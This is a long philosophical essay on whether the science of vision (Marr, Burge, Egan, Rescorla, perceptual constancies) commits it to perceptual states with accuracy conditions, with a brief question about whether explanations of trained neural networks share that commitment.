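# Accuracy conditions in the science of vision as grounds for representation, and whether explanations of trained networks share them

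## What are accuracy conditions, and how could a science be committed to them?

Perceptual psychology is the science of how people and other animals come to see, hear and feel the things around them. Its most developed branch, the science of vision, tries to explain how people see solid objects that keep their size, shape and colour, even though the light entering the eye forms a flat pattern that shifts as they move and as the lighting changes. Since Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, psychologists have treated what someone sees as a kind of estimate. The visual system settles on one of the many arrangements of objects that could have produced the pattern of light. The estimate is usually right, and psychologists call the result an illusion when it is wrong.

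Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. Tyler Burge holds that explanations in the science depend on inner states that can be right or wrong about the world, and that the success of these explanations is a good reason to believe in such states. Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), argues the same for the probabilistic models that many psychologists now use. Critics answer that describing states as right or wrong is only a convenient way to present the mathematics, or that a theory can predict well without describing anything inside the head. People now describe artificial neural networks in similar terms, but it is not obvious that an argument about eyes and brains applies to them.

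### States that can be right or wrong

The word "representation" causes much of the confusion because many scientists use it for almost any inner state that correlates with something outside. Burge and Rescorla use it more narrowly, for a state that presents the world as being some way and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Beliefs, intentions and perceptions all qualify, though they succeed or fail in different ways. A belief is true or false, an intention is fulfilled or frustrated, and a perceptual state is accurate or inaccurate. For example, someone who sees a thing as a green cube sees it accurately only if it is green and a cube.

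An *accuracy condition* is how the world must be for a perceptual state to be accurate. (Burge and Rescorla often say "veridicality condition", a wider term that also covers the truth of beliefs and the fulfilment of intentions.) A state can have such a condition without meeting it. When a person sees a white cube as green under a green lamp, their perceptual state is accurate only if the cube is green, but the cube is white. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), Burge gives pains and tickles as examples of sensations that are not, in themselves, accurate or inaccurate.

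An accuracy condition concerns a particular thing as well as a property. If someone sees a disc as 2 cm wide, the accuracy of the perception depends on the width of that disc, not on the width of another disc in the next room. According to the review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge likewise takes a perceptual state to have one element that picks out a particular and another that attributes a property, relation or kind to it.

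Philosophers also distinguish the *content* of a state, which is what it represents, from its *vehicle*, the physical state that represents it. The sentence "the disc is small" has the same content whether it is written in pencil or chalk. The vehicle of a visual estimate is presumably a pattern of activity in some population of neurons, and those neurons need not resemble what they represent. Nothing in the brain turns green when a person sees a green cube. The distinction can be hard to maintain. Schwarz, in *Review of Tyler Burge*, objects that the structures Burge calls contents, with parts that work like names and predicates, look more like vehicles.

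### One image, many discs

The *proximal stimulus* is the energy that reaches the sense organ, which for vision is the pattern of light on the retina. *Distal properties* are properties of things in the environment, such as size, distance, shape, and the share of light that a surface reflects. A plain disc shows how much the two can differ.

Let the disc face the viewer squarely. Call its width S, its distance d, and the angle it takes up at the eye θ. Half the disc's width and the distance to the disc are the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, with an angle of θ/2 at the eye. So tan(θ/2) equals S/2 divided by d, which rearranges to

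S = 2d·tan(θ/2)

An image fixes the angle an object subtends, but the object's size and distance can vary together. To produce an image of 2 degrees, a disc 60 cm away must be about 2.1 cm wide, since the tangent of 1 degree is about 0.01746. A disc 120 cm away must be about 4.2 cm wide, and one a kilometre away must be about 35 metres wide.

Many different scenes could have produced the same proximal stimulus, a problem called *underdetermination*. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr note in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that infinitely many three-dimensional scenes fit any one flat projection. Real viewers have more than one image to go on, since they have two eyes and can move their heads. Burge grants this in his lecture "Origins of Perception" (translated into Portuguese by Barcellos (2026) in *Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*), but he adds that the same problem arises for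 the wider range of inputs.

When the small disc moves from 60 cm to 120 cm away, its image shrinks to about 1 degree, but in ordinary conditions the viewer still sees a disc of much the same size. Psychologists call this size constancy. In general, a *perceptual constancy* is the capacity to perceive a distal property as the same while the proximal stimulus it causes changes. As Ganson and colleagues point out, moving an object away affects the image much as shrinking the object would, so a visual system with size constancy needs some way to tell the two apart. In terms of the formula, it needs a value for d, which the angle does not supply.

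The value can be wrong. Suppose the larger disc, 4.2 cm wide, hangs 120 cm away in a dark room with nothing to show its distance, and the visual system treats it as 60 cm away. The size estimate is then inaccurate, at 2.1 cm, half the real width.

By contrast, the statement that the image spans 2 degrees on the retina is a scientist's description of the light, and in this case it is true. A measurement error could make the statement false, but it would not make the image inaccurate, because the image does not present anything as being a certain way. It is 2 degrees wide just as a puddle is a metre wide. A visual system might also have a separate state that represents the visual angle, and that state could be inaccurate.

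On Rescorla's view, the estimate represents a size rather than the number 2.1. A psychologist who worked in inches would write 0.8 for the same estimate, and nobody supposes that the brain uses either unit.

### The thermostat

Even the image is about the disc in one legitimate sense, because it changes when the disc changes. One state *carries information* about another condition when the two vary together reliably, as smoke does with fire. Burge uses the term *information registration* for sensory states that vary with some condition, and that may have the function of doing so, without being accurate or inaccurate in any way that explains anything.

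An old-fashioned thermostat shows what he has in mind. It contains a strip of two joined metals, one of which shrinks more than the other in the cold. As the room cools, the strip bends, and at 19 degrees it closes a circuit that turns on the heating. The bend carries information about the room's temperature, which is why an engineer put the strip there. Does the strip also represent the temperature?

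If a lamp stands next to a thermostat, the thermostat's metal strip stays warm, the heating stays off, and the room gets cold. This happens because the lamp heats the strip, so the strip does not bend and the circuit stays open. The owner will say that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong, and everyone will understand. But saying that the strip misrepresented the room supplies no missing step in the explanation and predicts nothing that the physics did not already predict.

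Burge therefore counts an accuracy condition only if citing it adds to the explanation. Otherwise, mentioning it is "dispensable, redundant, and misleading", a phrase that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes from his book. *Burge on Perception and Representation*, a blog report of one of his talks, describes him applying the test to a mercury thermometer. The idea of getting the temperature right plays no part in explaining why the mercury stands where it does. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he notes that one can also treat an organism's DNA as a more or less accurate representation of its body, or a planet's present state as a representation of its usual orbit. Burge does not object to scientists using the word "representation" this broadly, for plants or for water pumps. He objects that the word then adds nothing to the statistical, causal and functional explanations they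 already have, and hides a difference that matters in psychology.

The test is harder to apply than it sounds, because someone has to judge whether citing accuracy improves an explanation. Schwarz accuses Burge of settling such cases by stipulation. Burge holds that smell mostly lacks accuracy conditions, and on Schwarz's reading he never considers what explanations might call for them. That is a fair complaint about how the test is used, but not an objection to the test itself. It means that applying the test requires comparing the explanation that cites accuracy with the best one that does not, to see what is lost by leaving accuracy out.

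The thermostat is an easy case because physics fully explains its behavior. The disc in the dark room is harder. A psychologist who says that the viewer's visual system has the distance wrong can use that one error to explain why the disc looks too small, and to predict that it will also look too near and that switching on the light will correct both. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can get the same predictions without mentioning error.

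### From a successful theory to belief in what it posits

Burge's full argument runs through the perceptual constancies, and Rescorla's through probability theory. They share a form, which is familiar from the rest of science:

1. A theory successfully explains some range of facts.
2. It explains them by positing X.
3. No rival that does without X explains them as well.
4. So there is reason to believe in X.

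Rescorla compares this argument to the usual case for believing in electrons, where X is subatomic particles. In vision science, X is perceptual states with accuracy conditions. The conclusion is fairly modest, because success is only evidence that a theory is at least approximately true. The theory may still need correction, and contrary evidence may outweigh the evidence from its success.

A critic can deny any of three claims. The first is that the theory posits X at all. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, denies this because she holds that the computational theory proper is mathematical, and that talk of what its states represent is a helpful gloss on it. The second is that no rival does as well. Philosophers have proposed several replacements, including pure neurophysiology and dynamical systems theory, which uses equations to describe how a system's state changes over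 time. Finally, a critic can accept both of these claims and still deny that success is a guide to truth.

These replies need different support. Finding out whether a theory posits accuracy conditions takes close reading. Appealing to a rival theory requires an actual rival to compare. Defending the probabilistic models, Rescorla gives the mere possibility of equally good models of another kind no more weight than physicists give the mere possibility of a physics without particles. Critics who deny that success indicates truth must also give up their belief in electrons, unless there is some special reason to doubt psychology. Rescorla finds that most people who doubt the probabilistic models want to keep believing in electrons, so they need to give such a reason.

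### Reading the commitment off the explanations

The close reading is difficult because vision scientists hardly ever use the phrase "accuracy condition". Rescorla concedes this about the models he favours, whose developers write about random variables and probability distributions. In his interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge describes his contribution as spelling out a framework that psychologists had assumed "without articulation".

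Even if scientists did use this vocabulary, that would not show that their science is committed to accuracy conditions, because they apply the word "representation" loosely. The evidence has to come from what their explanations are meant to explain and what they explain it with.

Rescorla finds accuracy conditions both in what psychologists explain and in how they explain it. They try to explain illusions, which are perceptual states that get the environment wrong. To explain how people judge size, they posit a size estimate, and the resulting perception is accurate only if the object has the estimated size. Without referring to size, they could not specify which estimate the model yields.

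Some scientists come close to saying this outright. Ganson and colleagues quote David Marr, whose computational theory shaped the modern field, as writing that perceptual processing usually "delivers a true description of what is there". They also quote the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, who traces illusions to false assumptions in visual processing. Ganson and colleagues still reject Burge's argument, because they see no deep connection between such processing and representation in his sense. Remarks like Marr's are weak evidence on their own, since a scientist can make them in passing, but they matter if removing them makes the explanation worse.

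The same question arises for trained networks. An engineer can show a network thousands of pictures of discs, each labelled with the disc's true width, and adjust the network's numerical weights until its answers come close to the labels. If the network still answers 2.1 cm for a picture of the 4.2 cm disc at 120 cm, the engineer will count that as an error. But the thermostat's owner could also call its behaviour an error, and that did not make the metal strip a representation. The question is whether the best explanation of the network's answer has to cite inner states that are accurate or inaccurate about the disc. The alternative is that the weights, the input and the history of training explain the answer completely, and the error exists only by the standards of the people who built and use the network.

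## Does Marr's theory of vision define visual states by what they represent?

Philosophers have probably searched hardest for accuracy conditions in David Marr's theory of vision. Marr developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s, and his book *Vision* came out in 1982, after his death. In his 1986 paper "Individualism and Psychology", Burge argued that the theory sorts visual states partly by what they represent, and that what they represent depends on the perceiver's normal surroundings. The resulting dispute ran through the 1990s. It is hard to follow because people often treated these two claims as one, although one can accept either and reject the other.

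### Marr's three levels

Marr thought that a full explanation of an information-processing machine has three levels. In the chapter *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The top level, which he calls the computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices. Addition suits the job because buying nothing should cost nothing, the bill should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether the customer pays for them in two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these requirements define addition. The middle level covers the representation and the algorithm. The machine might use Arabic numerals and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. The bottom level is the hardware. Different hardware can carry out the same algorithm, as when a child adds with a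 pencil and a machine adds with transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human viewers provided evidence against the earlier one, and Marr and Poggio replaced it without changing the computational theory.

Marr describes the task of vision as reliably deriving properties of the world from images of it. He praises the psychologist James Gibson for seeing that perception recovers "valid" properties of the external world, but thinks Gibson badly underestimated how hard this is. He also briefly explains that a straight stick looks bent in water because evolution has equipped our visual processing to cope with many changes, such as uneven lighting, but not with refraction. A heron, which pecks at fish from above the surface, may well correct for it.

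Marr contrasts human vision with that of the housefly. One of the fly's control systems steers it towards a small moving patch, using only the patch's angle in the visual field and how fast that angle changes. The system is tuned for another fly a few inches away, so if the patch is an elephant 100 yards off, the fly still chases it but fails to intercept it. Marr doubts that the fly represents surfaces. He thinks human vision gets much closer to objective facts, above all facts about shape. A lecture by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington helped persuade him. Some of her brain-damaged patients could not name an object or say what it was for, but could convey that they grasped its shape, even when they saw it from an odd angle.

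He therefore proposes a series of stages. The *primal sketch* describes brightness changes in the image. The *2½-D sketch* gives the orientation and rough distance of visible surfaces relative to the viewer, and the *3-D model* describes an object's shape independently of viewpoint. Marr applies the word "representation" to all of these, to the fly's states, and even to the raw array of light intensities, so his use of the word doesn't show whether a state has accuracy conditions.

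### How the theory finds edges

Marr and Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, worked out how to build the first part of the primal sketch. They start from an image, I(x, y), which gives the brightness at each point. Sudden changes in brightness are a clue to edges, but an image contains changes at many scales, from the grain of a table to its outline, and no single filter can deal with all of them.

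The procedure first smooths the image, replacing each value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights come from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve:

G(r) = (1/2πσ²)·exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the point and σ sets the width of the curve, so a large σ removes fine detail. Marr and Hildreth chose this curve because they wanted a filter that passes only a narrow range of scales and averages only nearby points. These aims conflict, and the Gaussian is the best possible compromise between them.

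The next step is to find where brightness changes fastest. Suppose a row of values rises from dark to light: 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The changes between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the largest is between 12 and 18. The differences between those changes are 2, 4, −4, −2, which switch from positive to negative at that same spot. A point where a quantity changes sign is called a *zero-crossing*, and it is easier to locate exactly than the top of a peak.

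In a flat image someone also has to choose a direction in which to measure the change. The Laplacian, written ∇², avoids the choice by adding the second derivatives along two perpendicular axes, and the total is the same whichever way the axes point. One filter can then do the work of many. It can put the zero-crossing slightly to one side if brightness varies unevenly along the edge, but in smoothed images this is usually a small problem. Smoothing and taking the Laplacian combine into a single operation, with the weights

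∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴)·(1 − r²/2σ²)·exp(−r²/2σ²)

The procedure applies this filter, marks the zero-crossings, and records short segments of them with their orientation and strength. It then repeats this with other values of σ. For example, Marr and Hildreth show a picture 320 elements wide filtered with σ at 8 elements and again at 4. Finally, the procedure combines the results and marks a single feature where zero-crossings from different filters coincide.

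Marr and Hildreth appeal to what they call spatial localization to explain why zero-crossings that coincide across scales should correspond to anything outside the eye. Image brightness changes with the lighting, with the distance or tilt of a surface, and with how much light a surface reflects, and each of these changes has a definite place. The visible world consists of contours, creases, scratches and shadows, and hardly ever of overlapping waves spread across an area. Coinciding zero-crossings are therefore likely to have one physical cause, such as a real edge or the border of a shadow, as Francescotti (1991) explains in *Externalism and Marr's Theory of Vision*. The mathematics does not guarantee this. In a world of ripples, fine and coarse zero-crossings could line up by accident, and the same calculation would mark edges where there were none.

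Spatial localization is a *constraint*, a regularity of the environment that visual processing relies on to resolve underdetermination. In *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success*, Morton treats this reliance on contingent regularities as central to Marr's theory.

Not all of the theory has lasted. In a 2009 foreword to Marr's *Vision* (1982), Marr's colleague Shimon Ullman says that the popular Canny edge detector used this approach to edges, but that later research challenged the central role of the 3-D models and computer vision had turned to describing how objects look from different angles. These changes matter less to the philosophical dispute, because it concerns the form of the explanation, which a better theory might share.

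### Three views of four points

Ullman himself supplied a constraint with a theorem attached. Suppose that a viewer sees nothing but four moving dots. Each image gives the position of every dot across and up, but not its depth. Ullman proved, as Egan (1991) reports in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, that three distinct views of four points fix their three-dimensional arrangement, provided that the points belong to a rigid body and do not all lie in one plane. (The views are orthographic, which means that they ignore perspective. They also leave open whether the real arrangement is the one found or its mirror image in depth.)

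Counting equations shows what rigidity contributes, though the count is not a proof. If depth is measured from one of the four dots, the other three each have an unknown depth in each of the three views, which makes nine unknowns. If the dots can move freely, the depths in one view don't constrain those in the next. But in a rigid body, the six distances between the dots stay the same. Setting the distances in the second view equal to those in the first gives six equations, and doing the same for the third view gives six more, for a total of 12 equations in nine unknowns.

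Ullman's rule is to interpret moving elements as a rigid body whenever they have a unique interpretation as one. Dots that move at random will usually fail this test, since 12 equations in nine unknowns rarely have a solution. But an experimenter could move four dots around a flat screen exactly as the corners of a turning pyramid would appear to. The calculation would then yield a solid pyramid that does not exist.

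It is natural to call that result inaccurate, because the visual system is applying a generally reliable rule to a case set up to fool it. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that the same mechanism could occur in a world where most things bend and stretch, although creatures that relied on it would probably not live long. It is less obvious what the mechanism's states would represent there, or whether they would represent anything.

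### Burge's physical duplicate

*Individualism* is the view that people who are physically identical inside must be in the same psychological states. Burge argues that Marr's theory conflicts with it. Egan reconstructs his argument in seven steps, which shorten to these:

1. Marr's theory explains vision by positing states that represent things.
2. What such a state represents depends on the things that normally cause it.
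3. Different things could normally cause the very same physical events in a person's eyes and nervous system.
4. That person's visual states would then represent different things, with no physical difference inside.
5. The theory sorts visual states by what they represent.
6. So physically identical people could be in different visual states, and individualism is false of the theory.

In an often-discussed version of the thought experiment, thin dark lines in a woman's retinal images normally come from cracks. Her physical duplicate lives in a world with different optical laws, where narrow shadows normally produce the same retinal images and the same brain activity. On Burge's view, the woman's state represents a crack, her duplicate's state represents a shadow, and each state is usually accurate.

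Burge thinks that surroundings affect how the theory *classifies* a state, not that shadows get into the duplicate's head by some route other than the eyes. Geologists likewise classify a rock as igneous or sedimentary by how it formed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a science must classify things by their causal powers, and that these depend on internal structure. Egan uses the example of rocks to show that Fodor is wrong, though she also rejects Burge's conclusion about vision.

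Burge's evidence for step 2 is that Marr decides what a state represents by asking what people can reliably detect and under which conditions. Burge infers that if a species reliably detected other properties, the theory would attribute other representations to it, even if its physical mechanisms were the same.

Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, separates the claims that Burge combines and says who holds which. Some of the main positions look like this:

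| | Content depends on the environment | Content depends only on what is inside |
|---|---|---|
| The theory sorts states by content | Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Martin Davies, Lawrence Shapiro | Gabriel Segal |
| The theory sorts states by form alone | Egan | Keith Butler |

### Whether content depends on the environment

Segal accepts that Marr's theory sorts states by content, but he denies step 2. He thinks the woman and her duplicate share a less specific content, which covers both cracks and shadows. Egan finds this unattractive because the content would need a clause for every possible normal cause, and it is hard to see how such a long list could help explain the next stage of processing. Segal has a point about the primal sketch, since edge detection groups creases, scratches and shadows together even in our own world. Egan's objection seems stronger for the 2½-D sketch, where a state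 is meant to give the slant of a surface, because the list of things that could take the place of a slant under strange optics has no obvious end.

Francescotti replies that Burge confuses using the environment to find out what a state represents with defining the state by the environment. A doctor who suspects malaria asks where the patient has travelled, but malaria is an infection with a certain parasite, wherever the patient caught it. Sunburn, however, is defined partly by its cause, so an identical burn from a lamp is not sunburn. Francescotti imagines psychologists who are convinced that the brain alone determines content and who study an unfamiliar animal. They would still have to ask which features of its surroundings it detects, and when, just as Marr did. So we cannot tell from Marr's method whether visual states are defined by the environment, as sunburn is, or only identified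 with its help, as malaria is.

This is a good reply to the argument from Marr's method, but it does not show that content is independent of the environment, and Francescotti does not claim it does. He also considers a defence of Burge according to which an information-processing system must be right most of the time, so the duplicate's states must represent shadows. He answers that only the typical human visual system has to be mostly right, so an unlucky individual in a bad environment could be mostly wrong.

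Butler likewise holds that vision scientists' practice does not show that they must define content by outside causes. Shapiro is closer to Burge, although he too criticises Burge's argument. Since the visual system's job is to specify the shapes and positions of things in the perceiver's surroundings, he thinks the states that do this job must be classified with reference to those surroundings.

This dispute is about which accuracy conditions visual states have, not whether they have them. Burge says the duplicate's state is accurate if there is a shadow. Segal says it is accurate if there is a crack or a shadow. Someone who follows Francescotti could say it represents a crack and is nearly always wrong.

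### Whether the theory sorts states by content at all

Egan's challenge is more serious for accuracy conditions because she attacks step 1. She thinks Burge has mistaken Marr's way of presenting the theory for the theory itself.

On Egan's account, a computational theory involves two mappings. The first groups physical states into symbols, for instance by counting any voltage from 5 to 10 as a "1". The second pairs the symbols with things in the world, such as numbers or surfaces. Only the first mapping determines which computational state a system is in. Physical duplicates have all the same groupings available, so they are computational duplicates, even if their symbols stand for different things. So Egan can agree with Burge that visual content depends on the environment and still say that Marr's theory is individualistic.

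Egan has some support in Marr's text. Marr describes the retina's filtering of the image with the formula ∇²G∗I, where ∗ means applying the filter at every point, and calls the formula "a precise specification of what the retina does" from a computational point of view. In the book's epilogue, he says that the formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip that carries out the same operation are all alike at the most general level of description. He also warns that the individual elements of the early primal sketch do not reliably match anything in the scene. Egan adds a thought experiment. If someone with ordinary vision moved to an environment where their visual states had different contents, Marr's theory would surely remain true of them, since their visual system would still compute the same functions in the same way.

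The evidence from the text is weaker than it looks. The formula covers what the retina computes, but Marr's top level also includes why the retina computes it, and for edges the reason is a fact about where brightness changes come from. The warning applies to early elements of the primal sketch, whereas Marr defines the 2½-D sketch in terms of surfaces and their distances, and Egan grants that its states can suitably be interpreted as representing the scene. Her thought experiment does not settle the matter either. The description of the mechanism would stay true after the move, but the claim that the mechanism recovers the shapes of things might become false. Whether Marr's theory stays true therefore depends on whether that claim is part of the theory, and Burge and Egan disagree about that.

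Egan still thinks content is useful. She compares it to the models physicists use to make equations intelligible, such as Maxwell's picture of lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes. This comparison later became her idea of a gloss. In Egan (1999), *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, she uses it to answer Shapiro. If a device that computes depth from the difference between the two eyes' images were put where light travels along bent paths, it would produce the same numbers as before, but they would no longer give depth. We need content to explain why the calculation amounts to seeing in our world, but she thinks we can explain this without sorting the device's states by content. This answers the claim that a task described in terms of the environment *must* have states defined by the environment. In giving this answer, she also concedes that an explanation of sight has to go beyond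 the formal description.

### The visex and the audex

Davies proposed a case meant to count against Egan's kind of view. In it, part of the visual system, the *visex*, computes depth from binocular disparity, the slight difference in an object's position in the two eyes' images. Another creature's auditory system has a physically identical part, the *audex*, which computes a property of sounds. Davies holds that a theory of the visex generalises over visexes as parts of visual systems, and that the visex's states therefore belong to different computational types from those of the audex.

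Egan draws the opposite lesson. She argues that swapping the two parts would not change how either creature behaves or what happens inside it, so a computational theory should count them as the same device. On her view, what the parts represent matters when we ask how each contributes to the larger system around it. This seems right for the case as Davies describes it, since it is hard to see what computational difference remains if the same formal operations run on the same symbols.

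Shagrir objects that Davies and Egan both assume that a physical device has one formal structure. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs, which gives 5 to 10 volts if both inputs are above 5, gives less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and gives between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. What the gate computes depends on where we divide "0" from "1":

| Inputs | Output | Dividing at 5 volts | Dividing at 2.5 volts |
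|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 volt | under 2.5 volts | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| 1 and 8 volts | 2.5 to 5 volts | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| 8 and 8 volts | over 5 volts | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

The same gate computes "and" if its voltages are divided into low and high at 5 volts, and "or" if they are divided at 2.5 volts. If neurons can work like this, the visex might use one computational structure to find depth while the audex, an identical part, uses the other to analyse sound. Vision scientists would describe only the structure used to find depth. Shagrir argues that nothing inside the device determines which structure that is, so what the states represent must help to determine it. The visex and the audex could then differ computationally even though they are identical parts.

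The argument supports less than Burge wanted, because the contents that make the difference are very abstract. It matters whether everything that produces a low reading belongs to a single class, but not whether that class consists of green things or round things. Egan asked Shagrir why such features should count as content at all, and he replied that they are mathematical structures of the things represented. Accuracy conditions are also hard to get from the argument, because in his examples Shagrir takes a state to represent whatever it reliably varies with. By that standard, the metal strip in a thermostat represents temperature. Someone could accept that the surroundings help determine what the visex computes and still deny that any of its states is accurate or inaccurate.

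## How does Burge argue from perceptual constancies to representation?

Burge's 1986 argument about Marr assumed that Marr's theory posits representational states. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he defends that assumption for perceptual psychology as a whole and proposes that representation begins with the perceptual constancies. On this view, a bee's vision represents the world and so can be inaccurate, but the sense of smell that guides a salmon back to its spawning ground does not represent anything.

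### The argument in steps

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The proximal stimulus underdetermines the scene that caused it.
2. Perceptual systems still arrive at a state that is specific to one of those scenes. They do so by law-like processes that favour some possible causes over others. Burge calls the laws *formation principles*.
3. These processes give animals perceptual constancies.
4. Successful explanations of these capacities cite states that are accurate or inaccurate about the environment. Explanations of other sensory capacities do not need to.
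5. Successful science is our best guide to what kinds of thing there are.
6. So perceptual representation is a real psychological kind, and the constancies mark where it begins.

The perception of shades of grey illustrates what a formation principle does. Suppose a sheet of paper reflects 60% of the light falling on it and a card beside it reflects 20%. If 100 units of light fall on each, the paper sends 60 units to the eye and the card sends 20. In half the light, they send 30 and 10. The ratio stays at 3 to 1, but a sheet that reflects 90% and a card that reflects 30% would give the same ratio. The psychologist Alan Gilchrist proposed that the visual system uses an anchoring rule that treats the highest luminance in view as white. Ganson and colleagues use his theory to show how one rule can explain both success and failure. If the scene contains something white, the rule gives roughly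 the right shades. If the lightest thing in view is the 60% sheet, the viewer sees light grey as white.

Burge takes formation principles to describe how the system works, much as the laws of optics describe a lens. He does not think that anyone applies such a rule, even unconsciously. Coliva (2012) explains in *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, Oxford, by Tyler Burge* that the processing lies beyond the perceiver's awareness and control, but that Burge attributes its results to the whole perceiver.

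Constancies matter to Burge because they involve perceiving the same property in different ways. Someone can see a square tile as square from directly above and from across the room, although the two retinal images differ. Burge takes these perceptions to present the same shape in two ways, much as "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to Venus in two ways.

In the book, Burge says that constancies are both necessary and sufficient for perception. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, he regards it as trivial that a system with perceptual constancies is perceptual, but he treats the claim that a system without them is not perceptual as mainly an empirical conjecture about actual animals. The first claim is trivial because he defines a constancy as a capacity to *represent* something as the same. So nobody can first observe a constancy and then infer that the animal represents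 something. Experimenters observe a response that stays the same while the stimulus changes, and the case for calling this a perceptual constancy rests on step 4, the claim about what explanations have to cite.

### Getting home without perception

To support that claim, Burge describes impressive feats that in his view can be explained without accuracy conditions. Many animals find their way by comparing a signal's strength on two sides of the body and turning towards the stronger side. This comparison explains the whole route, whether the signal is light, sound or a chemical in the water.

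Path integration is more sophisticated. Suppose an ant walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north. Its nest is now 5 metres away, and the ant heads for it in a nearly straight line that it has never walked before. To do this, it must keep a running total of its movements. In some species, the total depends on the energy that each step takes and the strain that each turn puts on the joints. Burge argues that the inputs, the arithmetic and the biological usefulness of the result explain the ant's return, without any state that is accurate or inaccurate about where the nest is. (He adds that many path integration systems take their input from perception, and those do represent space.)

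The ant is a harder case for Burge than the thermostat. Suppose someone picks the ant up just before it sets off for home and puts it down 2 metres further east. If it relies only on its running total, it will walk the same 5 metres in the same direction and end up 2 metres east of the nest. The ant seems to be wrong about where it is. Burge has to answer that the running total and the move are enough to explain why it misses the nest. But a critic can say something similar about the disc in the dark room, where the image, the assumed distance and the real distance explain why the disc looks too small.

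Burge needs to distinguish perceptual systems from other sensory systems, and he tries to do so by the kind of processing they use. He says perceptual systems have processes that relate to particular properties such as shape or lightness, whereas other sensory systems use general techniques such as weighting and averaging. He thinks mature science has already drawn this distinction, and he declines to give a general account of it, so step 4 rests on examples.

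Burge argues that biological function cannot replace accuracy. Adams and Maher, setting out his view in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, point out that a fast but inaccurate sensory system can serve an animal better than a slow and accurate one. Functioning well is therefore different from being accurate, although some philosophers think that the function of vision is primarily to guide action.

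Defenders of relational views of perception also reject the conclusion. They hold that to see a cube is to stand in a relation to that very cube, and that someone who hallucinates a cube is in a different kind of state. Burge replies that vision science is mostly about *ways* of perceiving things, which relational views leave out. Blur is one of his examples. When a short-sighted person takes off their glasses, nothing in the street becomes blurred, so the blur has to belong to how their visual system presents the street.

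### What the 2022 book adds

Burge keeps the constancies at the centre of *Perception* (2022), calling them "a central psychological natural kind" in the third chapter. He took the same position in an earlier talk, *Some Remarks on Perceptual Constancies* (2017), where he said that one type of scientific explanation applies to perception and another to merely registering information.

The main addition in *Perception* is a detailed account of perceptual content, including a formal semantics, which is a theory of how the accuracy conditions of a whole perception depend on its parts. The book also explains how this structure fits into an *iconic* format, which works more like a picture than a sentence. In 2010, according to Coliva, Burge had already compared perceptual content to a map or sketch from the viewer's position. Later chapters cover attention, memory, perceptual learning and the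 perception of causation and agency.

A semantics for visual states is a theory of what their accuracy conditions are, so it cannot establish that they have any. It could still strengthen the case indirectly, because if the structure Burge describes helps to explain how people remember what they saw or learn to see better, a psychology without content would have to replace those explanations too.

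### Distance from the angle of the eyes

When someone looks at a nearby object, their eyes turn inward until the two lines of sight meet at it. This is called *convergence*, and the angle between the lines is the vergence angle. For an object straight ahead, the eyes and the object form a triangle with two equal sides. If the eyes are a distance a apart and the vergence angle is v, cutting the triangle in half gives

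d = (a/2)/tan(v/2)

With eyes 6.3 cm apart and a vergence angle of 6 degrees, d is 3.15 divided by tan(3°), or about 60 cm. A vergence angle of 3 degrees gives about 120 cm. Convergence could therefore supply the distance that the visual system needs to work out the size of a disc. It is most useful at close range, because an error of a tenth of a degree changes the calculated distance by about 1 cm when the object is 60 cm away, but by about a metre when it is 6 metres away. A few psychologists doubt that people use convergence to see distance at all.

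Burge calls convergence one of the simplest constancies. A red circle, a blue square and a moving black body with a rough texture send very different light to the eyes, but a viewer can see all three as equally far away. Ganson and colleagues agree that seeing distance in this way is as good an example of perception as any, but they argue that it does not fit Burge's theory.

First, they deny that psychologists would count this stability as a constancy. Luminance depends on both lighting and reflectance, so a visual system with lightness constancy has to separate their effects. Convergence requires no such separation, because an object's colour or texture does not alter the vergence angle. The two cases also differ in experience. A tilted coin looks different in one respect while still looking round, but nothing can look different in distance while still looking equally far away.

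If Burge counts any stable response as a constancy, then someone who still tastes the juniper in slightly diluted gin has one too, yet Burge wants to keep most of taste out of perception. If he uses the word more narrowly, distance perception is a case of constraints without constancy. The visual system generally needs constraints to see depth, but the main mechanisms it uses are not constancy mechanisms.

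Convergence may not need constraints either. The retinal images alone don't determine the distance, but the visual system also receives signals about the position of the eyes. Ganson and colleagues argue that these signals and some geometry are enough to determine the distance to the point where the lines of sight meet. If so, someone can perceive distance without a constancy or a constraint.

Burge replies in his book that the geometry does not determine whether the viewer sees anything at the meeting point, because the stimulation may be abnormal and illusions may occur. Ganson and colleagues find hardly any argument in this reply. They think the task of convergence is to find the distance to the meeting point, whether or not an object is there.

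They are right about the meeting point, but Burge has more of an argument than they allow. Prism glasses could bend light so that a viewer has to turn their eyes inward by 6 degrees to look at a disc 120 cm away. The formula would then give 60 cm, which is correct for the point where the two lines would meet without the prisms. But if the viewer sees *the disc* as 60 cm away, they see it wrongly. To get from the angle of the eyes to the position of the disc, the visual system has to rely on a regularity of the environment, that light travels in straight lines from objects to the eyes. So convergence does involve something like a constraint.

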